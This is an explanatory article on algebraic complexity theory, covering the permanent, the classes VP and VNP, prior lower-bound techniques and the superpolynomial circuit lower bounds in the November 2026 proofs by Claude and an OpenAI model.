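# The November 2026 proofs that VP ≠ VNP, by Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model

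## Arithmetic circuits, the permanent, and the classes VP and VNP

On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's model Claude found one and an OpenAI model found the other. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979, and it became the central open problem of algebraic complexity theory, which studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Aaronson (2026) gives newcomers a short version of the conjecture in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It says that the permanent, a function of an n×n matrix, has no circuit of additions and multiplications whose size is polynomial in n, although the determinant, a very similar function, does have one.

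### Arithmetic circuits

An arithmetic circuit computes a polynomial from variables and constants. The constants come from a fixed field, which is a number system with the usual arithmetic, such as the real numbers or the integers modulo a prime. Each gate adds or multiplies two inputs or earlier results, and any result can be used by any number of later gates. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (Bürgisser, 2024) defines the size of a circuit as its number of addition and multiplication gates, so constants don't add to the size, whatever their value. There are no division gates, and subtraction doesn't need its own gate because a circuit can multiply by −1 and then add.

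A small circuit with inputs x and y can compute $(x+y)^4$. Gate 1 adds the inputs, gate 2 multiplies the result of gate 1 by itself, and gate 3 multiplies the result of gate 2 by itself. The circuit has size 3. The polynomial expands to $x^4+4x^3y+6x^2y^2+4xy^3+y^4$, but no gate computes those five terms separately. A circuit that uses each intermediate result only once is called a formula. The obvious formula for $(x+y)^4$ takes seven operations: four additions to make four copies of x+y, and three multiplications to combine them.

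Each gate also has a degree. A constant has degree 0 and a variable has degree 1. The degree of an addition gate is the larger of its two inputs' degrees, and the degree of a multiplication gate is their sum. In the example, the three gates have degrees 1, 2 and 4. Repeated squaring computes $x^{2^k}$ with only k gates, so the degree can grow exponentially with the number of gates. The definitions below therefore limit the degree as well as the size.

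A circuit must produce the right polynomial as an algebraic expression, and matching its values at every point is not always enough. Over the field with elements 0 and 1, for instance, $x^2$ and $x$ are different polynomials with the same value at every point.

A circuit for a polynomial gives an upper bound on how hard the polynomial is to compute. A lower bound is a proof that every circuit for the polynomial has at least a given size. Some lower bounds are easy to prove. A polynomial that depends on n variables needs at least n − 1 gates, since each gate combines only two inputs, and a polynomial of degree d needs at least $\log_2 d$ gates, since a gate can at most double the degree. These bounds are far smaller than what Valiant's conjecture requires.

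### The determinant and the permanent

For an n×n matrix A with entries $a_{ij}$, the two functions are

$$\det(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)},\qquad \operatorname{per}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)}.$$

Both sums run over the permutations σ of the numbers 1 to n. Each permutation picks one entry from every row without using a column twice, and the formula multiplies these entries together. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts those for which σ takes an odd number of swaps, which are half of them when n ≥ 2. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) gives the example of the matrix with rows 1 2 and 3 4, whose determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2 and whose permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

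Suppose a square matrix has a 1 in row i, column j if worker i can do job j, and a 0 otherwise. Its permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do.

Both sums have n! terms, too many to add up directly even for n = 30. The determinant can be computed faster because, thanks to its minus signs, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives rows 1 2 and 0 −2, and the determinant is now the product of the diagonal entries, 1·(−2) = −2. Gaussian elimination does this systematically and takes about $n^3$ operations. The same step can change the permanent, which in the example goes from 10 to −2.

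But Gaussian elimination uses division, which arithmetic circuits don't have. To clear the entry c below a, for example, one subtracts c/a times the first row. Bürgisser describes Volker Strassen's general technique for removing divisions, which gives a circuit of size about $n^5$. In 1984, Berkowitz found a direct method that uses about $n^4$ gates and works over any field.

Berkowitz's algorithm computes all the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial $\det(tI-A)$, whose constant term is the determinant up to sign. It splits an n × n matrix A into its corner entry a, the rest R of the first row, the rest C of the first column, and the remaining block M. It then forms the list 1, −a, −RC, −RMC, −RM²C and so on, and multiplies this by the list of coefficients already found for M, treating both lists as polynomials. The first n + 1 entries of the product are the coefficients for A. In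 the running example, a = 1, R = 2, C = 3 and M = 4. The first list is 1, −1, −6, and the characteristic polynomial of M is t − 4, with coefficients 1, −4. Their product begins 1, −5, −2, so the characteristic polynomial of A is $t^2-5t-2$ and the determinant is −2, computed without division. For a larger matrix, the algorithm starts from the single entry in the bottom-right corner and works outwards.

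Nobody has found anything comparable for the permanent. The best known method goes back to a formula that Ryser published in 1963:

$$\operatorname{per}(A)=\sum_{I}(-1)^{|I|}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j\notin I}a_{ij}\Big),$$

where I runs over all sets of columns. The idea is to start with too much and correct. The product of the row sums, (1+2)(3+4) = 21, contains the two wanted products 1·4 and 2·3, but also 1·3 and 2·4, which use a column twice. Deleting the first column and multiplying what remains gives 2·4 = 8; deleting the second gives 1·3 = 3. And 21 − 8 − 3 = 10. With more columns the subtractions overshoot and the formula adds some products back, hence the alternating signs. There are $2^n$ sets of columns, so written out naively the formula takes about $n^2 2^n$ operations. *An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009) gives $n2^n$,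 up to a constant factor, as the best known circuit size.

Naru News works out what this means for actual matrices, ignoring constant factors:

| Matrix | Products in the definition (n!) | Determinant ($n^4$) | Permanent by Ryser ($n^2 2^n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 3,628,800 | 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| 20×20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 160,000 | about 420 million |
| 30×30 | a 33-digit number | 810,000 | about 970 billion |

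Ryser's formula is an enormous improvement on the definition, and it is still exponential.

### VP and VNP

Growth is measured across a family of polynomials $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$, such as the determinants of all sizes. A family is in VP (the V is for Valiant) if there is a polynomial p such that, for every n, $f_n$ has at most p(n) variables, degree at most p(n), and a circuit of size at most p(n). The determinant is in VP by Berkowitz's algorithm. The family $x^{2^n}$ has very small circuits but is not in VP, because its degree, $2^n$, is too high.

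The definition does not require the circuits for different n to be related. A family can therefore be in VP even if no algorithm could generate its circuits. A proof that a family lies outside VP must rule out such circuits too.

VNP consists of the families that arise by summing a VP family over all 0/1 values of some of its variables:

$$f_n(x)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^{m}}g_n(x,e),$$

where $(g_n)$ is in VP and m grows at most polynomially in n. Every VP family is also in VNP, since one can take m = 0. The sum has $2^m$ terms, but that alone doesn't make it hard. For example, $\sum_e\prod_i(1+e_ix_i)$ over all $e\in\{0,1\}^n$ is simply $\prod_i(2+x_i)$, which takes 2n − 1 gates. VP = VNP would mean that every such sum has a shortcut of some kind.

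Ryser's formula puts the permanent in VNP almost at once. Let $e_j$ be 1 if column j stays and 0 if it goes. Then

$$\operatorname{per}(A)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n}(2e_j-1)\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_ja_{ij}\Big).$$

The factor $2e_j-1$ is −1 for every deleted column, which produces the alternating sign. A circuit of roughly $2n^2$ gates computes everything after the first summation sign.

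Bürgisser gives another way to see how close the permanent sits to the easy polynomials. Take new variables $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and multiply together the n expressions $a_{i1}y_1+\dots+a_{in}y_n$, one per row. That is a small circuit. For the running example the product is

$$(y_1+2y_2)(3y_1+4y_2)=3y_1^2+10y_1y_2+8y_2^2,$$

and the coefficient of $y_1y_2$ is the permanent, 10. So a small circuit can compute a polynomial that has the permanent as one of its coefficients, and if VP ≠ VNP there is no cheap general way to get a coefficient out.

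Valiant introduced these ideas in a conference paper, *Completeness classes in algebra*, and conjectured that VP ≠ VNP over every field. The names follow P and NP, the classes in the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Bürgisser calls the name VNP "a bit unfortunate", because a sum over all cases is closer to counting solutions than to deciding whether one exists.

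### Why one polynomial decides the question

VNP contains many families, but Valiant showed that to prove VP ≠ VNP it is enough to consider the permanent. His reductions only substitute variables or constants for the variables of a polynomial. For example, $xy+z$ is the permanent of the matrix with rows $(x, z)$ and $(1, y)$. Valiant's completeness theorem states that for every VNP family $(f_n)$ over a field of characteristic other than 2, each $f_n$ is the permanent of a matrix whose entries are variables and constants and whose side length grows at most polynomially in $n$.

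The argument in Bürgisser's survey first replaces the inner polynomial $g_n$ by one that has a small formula, which Valiant proved is always possible for a VNP sum. If that formula has fewer than s operations, a matrix of side 6s is enough. The construction turns matrices into networks. Think of the entry in row i and column j as a weight on an arrow from point i to point j. A permutation breaks the points up into closed loops, so the permanent adds up, over all ways to cover every point exactly once with such loops, the product of the weights on the arrows used. The proof then goes in three steps:

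- Build a network whose loop covers add up to $g_n$. Some of its arrows carry the variables $y_1, y_2, \dots$ over which the VNP sum runs.
- Work out what summing over y = 0 and y = 1 does to each term. A term that contains y survives only when y = 1, so it counts once. A term without y counts twice. For each such variable, attach an extra ring of points with exactly these multiplicities: one cover for each nonempty set of its special arrows and two covers for the empty set.
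- Tie each special arrow in the ring to one arrow that carried y, so that a cover uses both arrows or neither. A small gadget of three points does this. Its weights include negative numbers, and the covers that use only one of the two arrows cancel out.

This works for the permanent because of the cancellation in the last step. Bürgisser remarks that a gadget with the same properties for the determinant would have implied VP = VNP, and that no such gadget exists.

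By the theorem, if the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, every VNP family would too, because substituting variables and constants into a circuit adds no gates. VP would then equal VNP. Conversely, the permanent is itself in VNP, so if VP = VNP, it has polynomial-size circuits. Families in VNP that yield every VNP family by such substitutions are called VNP-complete, and proving that any one of them has no polynomial-size circuits proves VP ≠ VNP. Both November proofs establish a superpolynomial lower bound on the permanent's circuit size, one that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

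### Characteristic 2

The characteristic of a field is the smallest positive number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if no such number exists. The real numbers have characteristic 0 and the integers modulo 2 have characteristic 2. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so −1 and 1 are the same element, the signs in the determinant make no difference, and the permanent equals the determinant. For the same reason, the determinant and permanent of any integer matrix differ by an even number. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, has determinant −2 and permanent 10.

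So the permanent is in VP over these fields and can't serve as the hard example. Valiant's completeness proof fails there because it uses the constant 1/2, as *Interpolation in Valiant's theory* (2007) notes, and in characteristic 2 that would mean dividing by zero.

The replacement is the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. It has the same form as the permanent but keeps only the permutations that form a single loop through all n points. For n = 3 the permanent has six terms and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial has two:

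$$x_{12}x_{23}x_{31}+x_{13}x_{32}x_{21}.$$

The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial has one variable for each possible one-way road between n towns. If each variable is 1 when the road exists and 0 when it doesn't, the polynomial counts the round trips that visit every town exactly once. Valiant proved that it is VNP-complete over every field, so a superpolynomial lower bound on its circuit size also settles the conjecture in characteristic 2, which the permanent leaves open. The full conjecture includes that case. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports the title of Anthropic's paper as "VP ≠ VNP over every field", which includes it too. Bürgisser showed in 2000 that the truth of the conjecture over a field depends only on the field's characteristic, so fields do not have to be treated one by one.

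### Determinantal complexity and border circuits

Researchers working on the conjecture often measure a polynomial by its determinantal complexity instead of its circuit size. This is the smallest $n$ for which the polynomial is the determinant of an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are affine, meaning that each is a constant plus constant multiples of the variables. The 2×2 permanent, $ad+bc$, is the determinant of the matrix with rows $(a, -b)$ and $(c, d)$, so its determinantal complexity is 2.

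Flipping signs works only in this smallest case. Pólya asked in 1913 whether it could turn larger permanents into determinants, and Szegő showed the same year that it could not. Over the complex numbers, the smallest matrix whose determinant equals the 3×3 permanent has side 7. Grenet constructed a matrix of side $2^n-1$ for the n×n permanent for every n, which is again exponential.

Dutta and Lysikov (2025), in *Recent Advances in Debordering Methods*, compare the two versions of the problem. VP ≠ VNP means that the circuit size of the permanent is not polynomially bounded; the determinant versus permanent problem is to show that its determinantal complexity is not polynomially bounded. The circuit statement is stronger. If the permanent were the determinant of a polynomial-size matrix, applying Berkowitz's circuit for the determinant to that matrix would give a polynomial-size circuit for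 the permanent. Known methods for converting a circuit to a determinant increase the size more. A circuit of size $s$ and degree $d$ becomes a formula of size $(sd)^{O(\log d)}$, and a formula of size $t$ becomes a determinant of side at most $t + 1$. A polynomial-size circuit for the permanent would therefore give a determinant of size quasi-polynomial in $n$, meaning at most 2 to a fixed power of $\log n$, a bound that grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

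A border circuit, by contrast, is still a circuit, but it only has to approximate its polynomial. Besides ordinary constants it may use a symbol ε and expressions such as 1/ε, all free of charge, and what counts is the polynomial that remains when one sets ε to 0 in the final result. Bürgisser's example is

$$\frac{(u+\varepsilon u')(v+\varepsilon v')(w+\varepsilon w')-uvw}{\varepsilon}\ \longrightarrow\ u'vw+uv'w+uvw'.$$

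The polynomial on the right is a sum of three products, each with one linear factor in u and u′, one in v and v′, and one in w and w′. It cannot be written exactly as a sum of two such products, but the left-hand side uses only two and gets arbitrarily close to it. Over the complex numbers, this algebraic notion of approximation agrees with ordinary limits of the coefficients.

Every ordinary circuit is also a border circuit, so a lower bound for border circuits also holds for ordinary ones. It is unclear how much taking limits helps. In 2024 Bürgisser listed as an open question whether polynomial-size border circuits can compute any family of polynomial degree that lies outside VP.

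## What was known before November 2026

In October 2026 the best lower bound for the permanent's circuit size was of order $n^2\log\log n$. That is barely more than the $n^2-1$ gates a circuit needs just to combine all the entries of the matrix, while the best known circuits are exponentially large. Researchers got further when they restricted the circuit or replaced it with something weaker. These are the bounds for the n×n permanent, without constant factors:

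| Way of computing the permanent | Lower bound, end of 2025 | Lower bound, October 2026 | Smallest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | $n^2$ | $n^2\log\log n$ | $n2^n$ |
| Formula | $n^3$ | $n^4/\log n$ | $n^22^n$ |
| Determinant of an affine matrix (side length) | $n^2$ | $n^3$ | $2^n$ |
| Circuit of constant depth | superpolynomial | superpolynomial | $n^22^n$ |

### General circuits: counting solutions

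The strongest bounds for general circuits go back to an idea Strassen published in 1973, that the equations a small circuit describes can't have many solutions. *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (Kumar and Volk, 2026) summarizes this idea.

A circuit that computes both $x^3$ and $y^3$ needs at least four multiplications. The equations $x^3=1$ and $y^3=1$ have three complex solutions each, so nine pairs (x, y) solve both. If the result of each multiplication in the circuit gets its own variable, each multiplication becomes an equation of degree 2, such as $v=x\cdot x$. Additions need no new equations, and setting the two outputs to 1 adds only equations of degree 1. By Bézout's theorem, a system of equations has at most as many isolated solutions as the product of their degrees, which is $2^q$ for q multiplications. So $2^q\ge 9$, which requires $q\ge 4$. Four multiplications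 are also enough, two for each cube.

With k variables and the powers $x_i^{d-1}$, the same count gives at least $k\log_2(d-1)$ multiplications. But this bound is for computing k polynomials at once, and the permanent is a single polynomial. In 1983 Baur and Strassen extended the method to single polynomials by showing how to turn a circuit for one polynomial into a circuit for all its partial derivatives. Their construction applies the chain rule backwards from the output and reuses the intermediate results. If the original circuit has L gates, the new one needs at most 3L multiplications. The partial derivatives of $(x_1^d+\dots+x_k^d)/d$ are exactly the powers $x_i^{d-1}$, so computing this power sum takes at least $\frac13 k\log_2(d-1)$ gates.

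For d = k this is of order k log k, which is optimal up to a constant factor, because repeated squaring computes each power with about log k gates. So the method gives its best bounds for polynomials that are easy to compute. For the n×n permanent, it cannot give a lower bound above about $n^2\log n$. The permanent has $n^2$ variables and its derivatives have degree n − 1, so the system has at most $(n-1)^{n^2}$ isolated solutions, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of this number.

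Nobody had reached even this ceiling for the permanent. Its derivatives are the permanents of the (n−1)×(n−1) submatrices, which all vanish whenever two rows of the matrix are zero. The counting argument requires the set where all the derivatives vanish to be small, but making two rows zero imposes only 2n conditions on the $n^2$ variables. Applying the argument directly therefore gives a bound of at most order n log n, which is worse than the trivial bound.

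OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results that an internal model found, got around this in August 2026 by replacing some entries of the matrix with constants. A small example of the idea is

$$\operatorname{per}\begin{pmatrix}a&b&1&1\\c&d&1&1\\p&q&1&-1\\r&s&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=2(ps+qr)-2(ad+bc).$$

The first two columns must use two of the four rows. If they use one row from the top half and one from the bottom half, the remaining constants have permanent 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0, so these terms cancel. The other terms form a sum of two smaller permanents with no variables in common. The general construction keeps a constant fraction of the $n^2$ variables, and the derivatives of the resulting polynomial vanish together only on a sufficiently small set. However, the polynomial's degree is only about $\frac14\log_2 n$. The bound depends on the logarithm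 of the degree, so it is $n^2\log\log n$.

The bound with its explicit constant is $\frac{n^2}{144}(\log_2\log_2 n-3)$, which exceeds $n^2$ only when $n$ is larger than $2^{2^{147}}$, so the improvement is only asymptotic. *An $n^2\log\log n$ Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (2026) gives a bound of the same order for circuits that may also divide.

Experts disagreed about how important this result was. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, said it excited him more than any other result in OpenAI's collection. A commenter on his blog replied that it was just an application of Baur and Strassen's method, and weaker than the N log N bound that the method gives for other polynomials in N variables. Aaronson answered that this made it even stranger that the bound for such a famous polynomial had stayed at $n^2$ for decades. Another commenter pointed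 out that the argument can't separate the permanent from polynomials with small circuits, such as the elementary symmetric polynomials, so it's hard to see it as a route to VP ≠ VNP. The method can't prove a bound above $n^2\log n$, which supports this last objection.

### Formulas: counting independent coefficients

Formulas can't reuse intermediate results, which makes stronger lower bounds possible. The classical bound for the permanent was $n^3$, and OpenAI's collection raised it to $n^4/\log n$. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, an undated manuscript that Anthropic hosts, proves a bound of the same order.

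Both proofs pick k matrix entries, no two in the same row or column, and treat the permanent as a polynomial in these k variables. Its $2^k$ coefficients are polynomials in the remaining entries. Suppose the chosen variables label t leaves of the formula. The rest of the formula can only change an intermediate value u into Au + B, and at most about 4t of these A's and B's matter. The coefficients are all polynomials in these A's and B's. So if r of the coefficients are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation relates them, then t is at least about r/4.

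For a group of k matrix entries, with k about 2 log n, the permanent has order $n^2$ independent coefficients. The matrix splits into about $n^2/k$ such groups, and each requires order $n^2$ leaves of its own, for a total of order $n^4/\log n$. For the determinant, the same k entries give at most $k^2+1$ independent coefficients, so this argument distinguishes the two polynomials.

This method cannot give a better bound, however. A group of k entries has at most $2^k$ coefficients, and at most $n^2$ of them can be independent because there are only $n^2$ variables, so groups of logarithmic size are already the best choice. Even a superpolynomial lower bound for formulas would not have been enough to settle Valiant's conjecture. A polynomial-size circuit for the permanent would only give a formula of size $n^{O(\log n)}$, so the formula bound would have to grow faster than that.

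### Depth reduction and shallow circuits

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. In 1983 Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff proved that every VP circuit can be converted to a polynomial-size circuit of depth only $O(\log^2 n)$ (Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

The conversion works by repeatedly halving the degree. It first rebuilds the circuit so that all terms at any one gate have the same degree. Consider a path from an output of degree d down to the inputs that always follows the input of higher degree at a multiplication gate. The path must pass through a multiplication gate where the degree falls from above d/2 to at most d/2. Grouping the terms of the output by this gate gives a sum of products, with at most one product per gate of the original circuit, and every factor has degree at most d/2. Repeating this on the factors leaves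 only linear polynomials after about log d rounds. Each round needs about log s layers of two-input additions to add up its products, where s is the size of the original circuit. For a VP family, log d and log s are both of order log n.

One can also stop halfway, when the factors have degree about $\sqrt d$, and write each factor out term by term. If gates may have any number of inputs, this gives a depth-four circuit, which is a sum of products of sums of products. Agrawal and Vinay introduced this kind of reduction in 2008, and Koiran and Tavenas sharpened it. A polynomial-size circuit of any depth for the permanent would therefore yield a depth-four circuit of size $n^{O(\sqrt n)}$, so a depth-four lower bound for the permanent that grows faster than this would prove VP ≠ VNP.

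This made shallow circuits look like a promising place to start, but for a long time no one could prove strong lower bounds even for them. According to *Improved Low-Depth Set-Multilinear Circuit Lower Bounds* (2022), the best known lower bound for depth-three circuits was slightly below cubic until 2021. That year, Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved superpolynomial lower bounds for every constant depth.

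Their polynomial is one entry of the product of d n×n matrices whose entries are all separate variables. Every term contains exactly one variable from each matrix. The first part of the proof converts a constant-depth circuit into one where every term of every intermediate polynomial contains at most one variable from each matrix. This multiplies the circuit's size by about $d^{O(d)}$, so the proof works only if d is slightly smaller than log n.

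The second part uses a rank method. It divides the d matrices into two groups and arranges the polynomial's coefficients in a table, with a row for each choice of variables from the first group and a column for each choice from the second. If a small shallow circuit of the converted kind computes the polynomial, this table has low rank. The table for the matrix product has a rank too high for any such circuit to be small. This gives a lower bound on the circuit size of the form $n^{d^{\varepsilon}}$, where ε is positive and depends only on the depth.

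The proof by Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas required a field of characteristic 0 or large characteristic, and Forbes removed this condition in 2024. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) explains that the permanent therefore has no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth over any field, because substituting variables and constants into a permanent of polynomial size gives the matrix product.

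The 2021 bound is too weak to combine with depth reduction. Depth four requires a bound above $n^{O(\sqrt n)}$, but the 2021 argument can't give more than about $n^{\log n}$ because d has to stay below log n. Greater depth doesn't help, because the exponent ε shrinks exponentially as the depth grows. The bound becomes trivial at a depth of about log log log n, while general circuits would need a bound at depth $\log^2 n$.

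A more basic problem is that the matrix product is in VP, since one can multiply the matrices one after another. The 2021 theorem shows that shallow circuits are weak, and it holds for the permanent only because the permanent contains this easy polynomial, which shallow circuits can't compute efficiently. Separating VP from VNP requires an argument that fails for every polynomial in VP.

### Determinantal complexity: from linear to cubic

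An m×m determinant of affine entries has degree at most m, so writing the n×n permanent, which has degree n, as such a determinant requires a matrix of side at least n. Kumar and Volk recount that several researchers had raised this lower bound on determinantal complexity only to about $\sqrt2\,n$ before Mignon and Ressayre proved a bound of $n^2/2$ in 2004.

Mignon and Ressayre compared second derivatives at a point where both sides are zero. Suppose the permanent is the determinant of an m×m matrix. At a zero of the permanent this matrix is singular, and in the typical case row and column operations turn it into the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1, …, 1. If one now changes the entries by small amounts $y_{ij}$, the second-order part of the determinant is

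$$\sum_{i=2}^{m}\left(y_{11}y_{ii}-y_{1i}y_{i1}\right).$$

This depends on only 2m linear combinations of the changes: $y_{11}$, the sum of the other diagonal changes, and the 2(m−1) remaining entries of the first row and column. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has rank at most 2m. More singular matrices don't give a higher rank.

For the permanent, a suitable zero is the n × n matrix with 1 − n in one corner and 1 everywhere else. Its permanent is (1−n)(n−1)! + (n−1)(n−1)! = 0, and for n ≥ 3 the matrix of second derivatives there has full rank $n^2$, so $n^2\le 2m$. Many other zeros give weaker bounds, as *Bounds on Determinantal Complexity of Two Types of Generalized Permanents* (2022) notes.

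This argument can never give more than half the number of variables. Cai, Chen and Li extended the quadratic bound to fields of every characteristic except 2, and Landsberg, Manivel and Ressayre proved it for limits of determinants. But the best general bound remained quadratic for about two decades. Kumar and Volk's *A Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (2020) describes one exponential bound, which Landsberg and Ressayre proved only for matrices that respect certain symmetries of the permanent. In the original problem, the smallest matrix need not respect them.

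The exact values for small matrices suggest that the determinantal complexity of the permanent grows exponentially. Grenet's matrix of side $2^n-1$ was already known to be the smallest possible for n = 3, and *The determinantal complexity of the 4×4 permanent is 15* (2026) shows the same for n = 4, where Mignon and Ressayre's lower bound is only 8.

In 2026 the asymptotic bounds finally improved, and AI was involved in much of this work. The first improvement was for the power sum $x_1^n+\dots+x_n^n$, whose best lower bound had been about 1.5n. In June, Sheshadri (2026) raised it to nearly order $n^2$ in *A near-quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity*, and a later version of the paper reached order $n^2$. Kumar and Volk could not follow his AI-written argument despite "considerable effort". They used ChatGPT to work through parts of it and in September published a short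 proof of their own.

Their proof adapts Strassen's idea of counting solutions. If a polynomial f is the determinant of an m×m matrix M(x), then at most points where f is zero, M(x) has rank m − 1. At such a point, up to scaling, only one nonzero row vector u satisfies uM(x) = 0 and only one nonzero column vector v satisfies M(x)v = 0. The partial derivatives of f there are proportional to $uM_iv$, where $M_i$ holds the coefficients of $x_i$ in M. Equations between the derivatives of f, which can have high degree, therefore become equations of degree 2 in u and v. These vectors add about 2m unknowns, so a small matrix allows few solutions, and the power sum has too many for M to be small.

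OpenAI used equations of this kind in a manuscript of 24 September to prove a cubic lower bound for the permanent, which also holds for limits of determinants. Sheshadri (2026), in *Conormal Lower Bounds for Determinantal Complexity*, then showed that a broad class of such arguments can't prove a bound above order dN for a polynomial of degree d in N variables. The permanent has d = n and N = $n^2$, so these arguments can't prove a bound above order $n^3$ for it, and OpenAI's bound was already of that order.

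### Geometric Complexity Theory

Mulmuley and Sohoni had proposed a more ambitious plan in 2001, called Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses symmetry to study which polynomials are determinants or limits of determinants. Its long-term goal was to resolve P versus NP, and its first target was the permanent versus determinant problem.

The orbit of the m×m determinant is the set of polynomials obtained from it by invertible linear changes of its $m^2$ variables. The orbit closure also includes all limits of these polynomials. Multiplying the n×n permanent by a power of an extra variable gives the padded permanent, $z^{m-n}\operatorname{per}_n$, which has the same degree as the determinant. The padded permanent lies in the orbit closure exactly when the permanent is a limit of determinants of m×m matrices with affine entries. The geometric problem is to show that the padded permanent lies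 outside the closure whenever m grows only polynomially in n.

To show that a point lies outside such a set, one can look for a test polynomial in the coefficients that is zero on the whole set but not at the point. For example, over the complex numbers, $ax^2+bxy+cy^2$ is the square of a linear polynomial exactly when $b^2-4ac=0$. For $xy$ this expression equals 1, so $xy$ is neither a square nor a limit of squares.

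For large determinants, the test polynomials have too many variables to write down, so mathematicians use symmetry to study them. A linear change of variables also acts on the test polynomials, and representation theory splits them into basic types, each of which can occur more than once. In the example, $b^2-4ac$ is a type by itself, because a change of variables only multiplies it by a constant. Test polynomials of this type vanish on all squares but not on the orbit of xy.

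If the padded permanent lay in the determinant's orbit closure, its own orbit closure would lie there too. Every type of test polynomial would then occur at least as often on the determinant's closure as on the permanent's, counting for each closure only the polynomials that don't vanish on it. A type that violates this is an obstruction, and finding one proves a lower bound. Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to find the simplest kind, an occurrence obstruction, a type that occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant. Finding one would only require deciding whether certain numbers are zero.

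Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova proved in 2016 that occurrence obstructions can't give a superpolynomial lower bound. If the determinant has side at least $n^{25}$, every type that occurs for the padded n×n permanent also occurs for the determinant, so these obstructions can't give a lower bound above $n^{25}$.

Their theorem doesn't rule out the whole programme. A type could still occur for both polynomials but more often for the permanent, and such a multiplicity obstruction would also prove a lower bound. Multiplicity obstructions are much harder to find, since one has to compare two positive multiplicities, and even computing one is difficult.

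## The two theorems and the size of their bounds

The two November theorems apply to general circuits, with no limit on depth and no symmetry condition. Claude's main theorem, as Faisal reports it, is that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large enough m, every arithmetic circuit for the m×m permanent has more than

$$m^{\,c(\log m)^{1/3}}$$

gates. Claude's paper proves the same bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, and for border circuits.

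OpenAI's theorem has the same shape, with a somewhat smaller bound. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, circuits for the n×n permanent need size

$$\exp\!\big(\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})\big),$$

and so do border circuits. The symbol Ω means "at least some positive constant times", for all large enough n. Neither statement gives a value for its constant or a matrix size from which the bound holds.

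Both permanent bounds hold over all fields of characteristic other than 2, according to Aaronson.

| | Claude's paper | OpenAI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ | $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})}$ |
| Polynomial | Permanent, Hamiltonian cycle polynomial | Permanent |
| Fields | Permanent: characteristic other than 2; Hamiltonian cycle polynomial: all fields | Characteristic other than 2 |
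| Border circuits | Same bound | Same bound |
| Length | 70 pages | 30 pages |

### Why both bounds are superpolynomial

The table gives Claude's bound in the form that Fortnow uses, which is easier to compare with OpenAI's. With logarithms to base 2, m is the same as $2^{\log m}$, so

$$m^{\,c(\log m)^{1/3}}=\left(2^{\log m}\right)^{c(\log m)^{1/3}}=2^{\,c\,(\log m)\,(\log m)^{1/3}}=2^{\,c(\log m)^{4/3}}.$$

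The same step in reverse turns OpenAI's bound into $n^{c(\log n)^{1/4}}$. If the original statement uses e and natural logarithms, switching to base 2 multiplies the constant by about 0.91, which doesn't matter because the theorem does not specify the constant.

Written as powers of n, both bounds have an exponent that grows with n. A polynomial has a fixed exponent k, and Claude's bound is larger than $n^k$ as soon as

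$$c(\log n)^{1/3}>k,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>2^{(k/c)^3}.$$

For OpenAI's bound the condition is $n>2^{(k/c)^4}$, which every large enough n satisfies for any k and any positive c. The bound also eventually exceeds polynomials with more terms or large coefficients, since $n^{k+1}$ eventually exceeds any polynomial of degree k.

Doubling n always multiplies $n^k$ by the same factor, $2^k$. With c = 1, it multiplies Claude's bound by about 16 when n is $2^{27}$ and by about 10,000 when n is $2^{1000}$. This factor keeps growing, but slowly. An exponential function such as $2^n$ grows much faster still, because doubling n squares $2^n$.

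If the permanent were in VP, some polynomial p(n) would bound its circuit size for every n. To disprove this, it is enough to find, for each polynomial p, a single n at which every circuit for the permanent has more than p(n) gates. Both theorems prove the stronger result that, for each p, this holds for all sufficiently large n.

### The fields and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial

A lower bound over one field doesn't automatically carry over to another, because some shortcuts exist only in certain characteristics. Over the complex numbers, the obvious circuit for $x^3+y^3$ takes five gates: two multiplications for each cube and one addition. In characteristic 3,

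$$(x+y)^3=x^3+3x^2y+3xy^2+y^3=x^3+y^3,$$

because 3 = 0, and the left-hand side takes only three gates. A circuit for the permanent in characteristic 3 could use identities like this one, and a proof over the complex numbers wouldn't rule it out. The theorems therefore cover many different questions at once, one for each characteristic.

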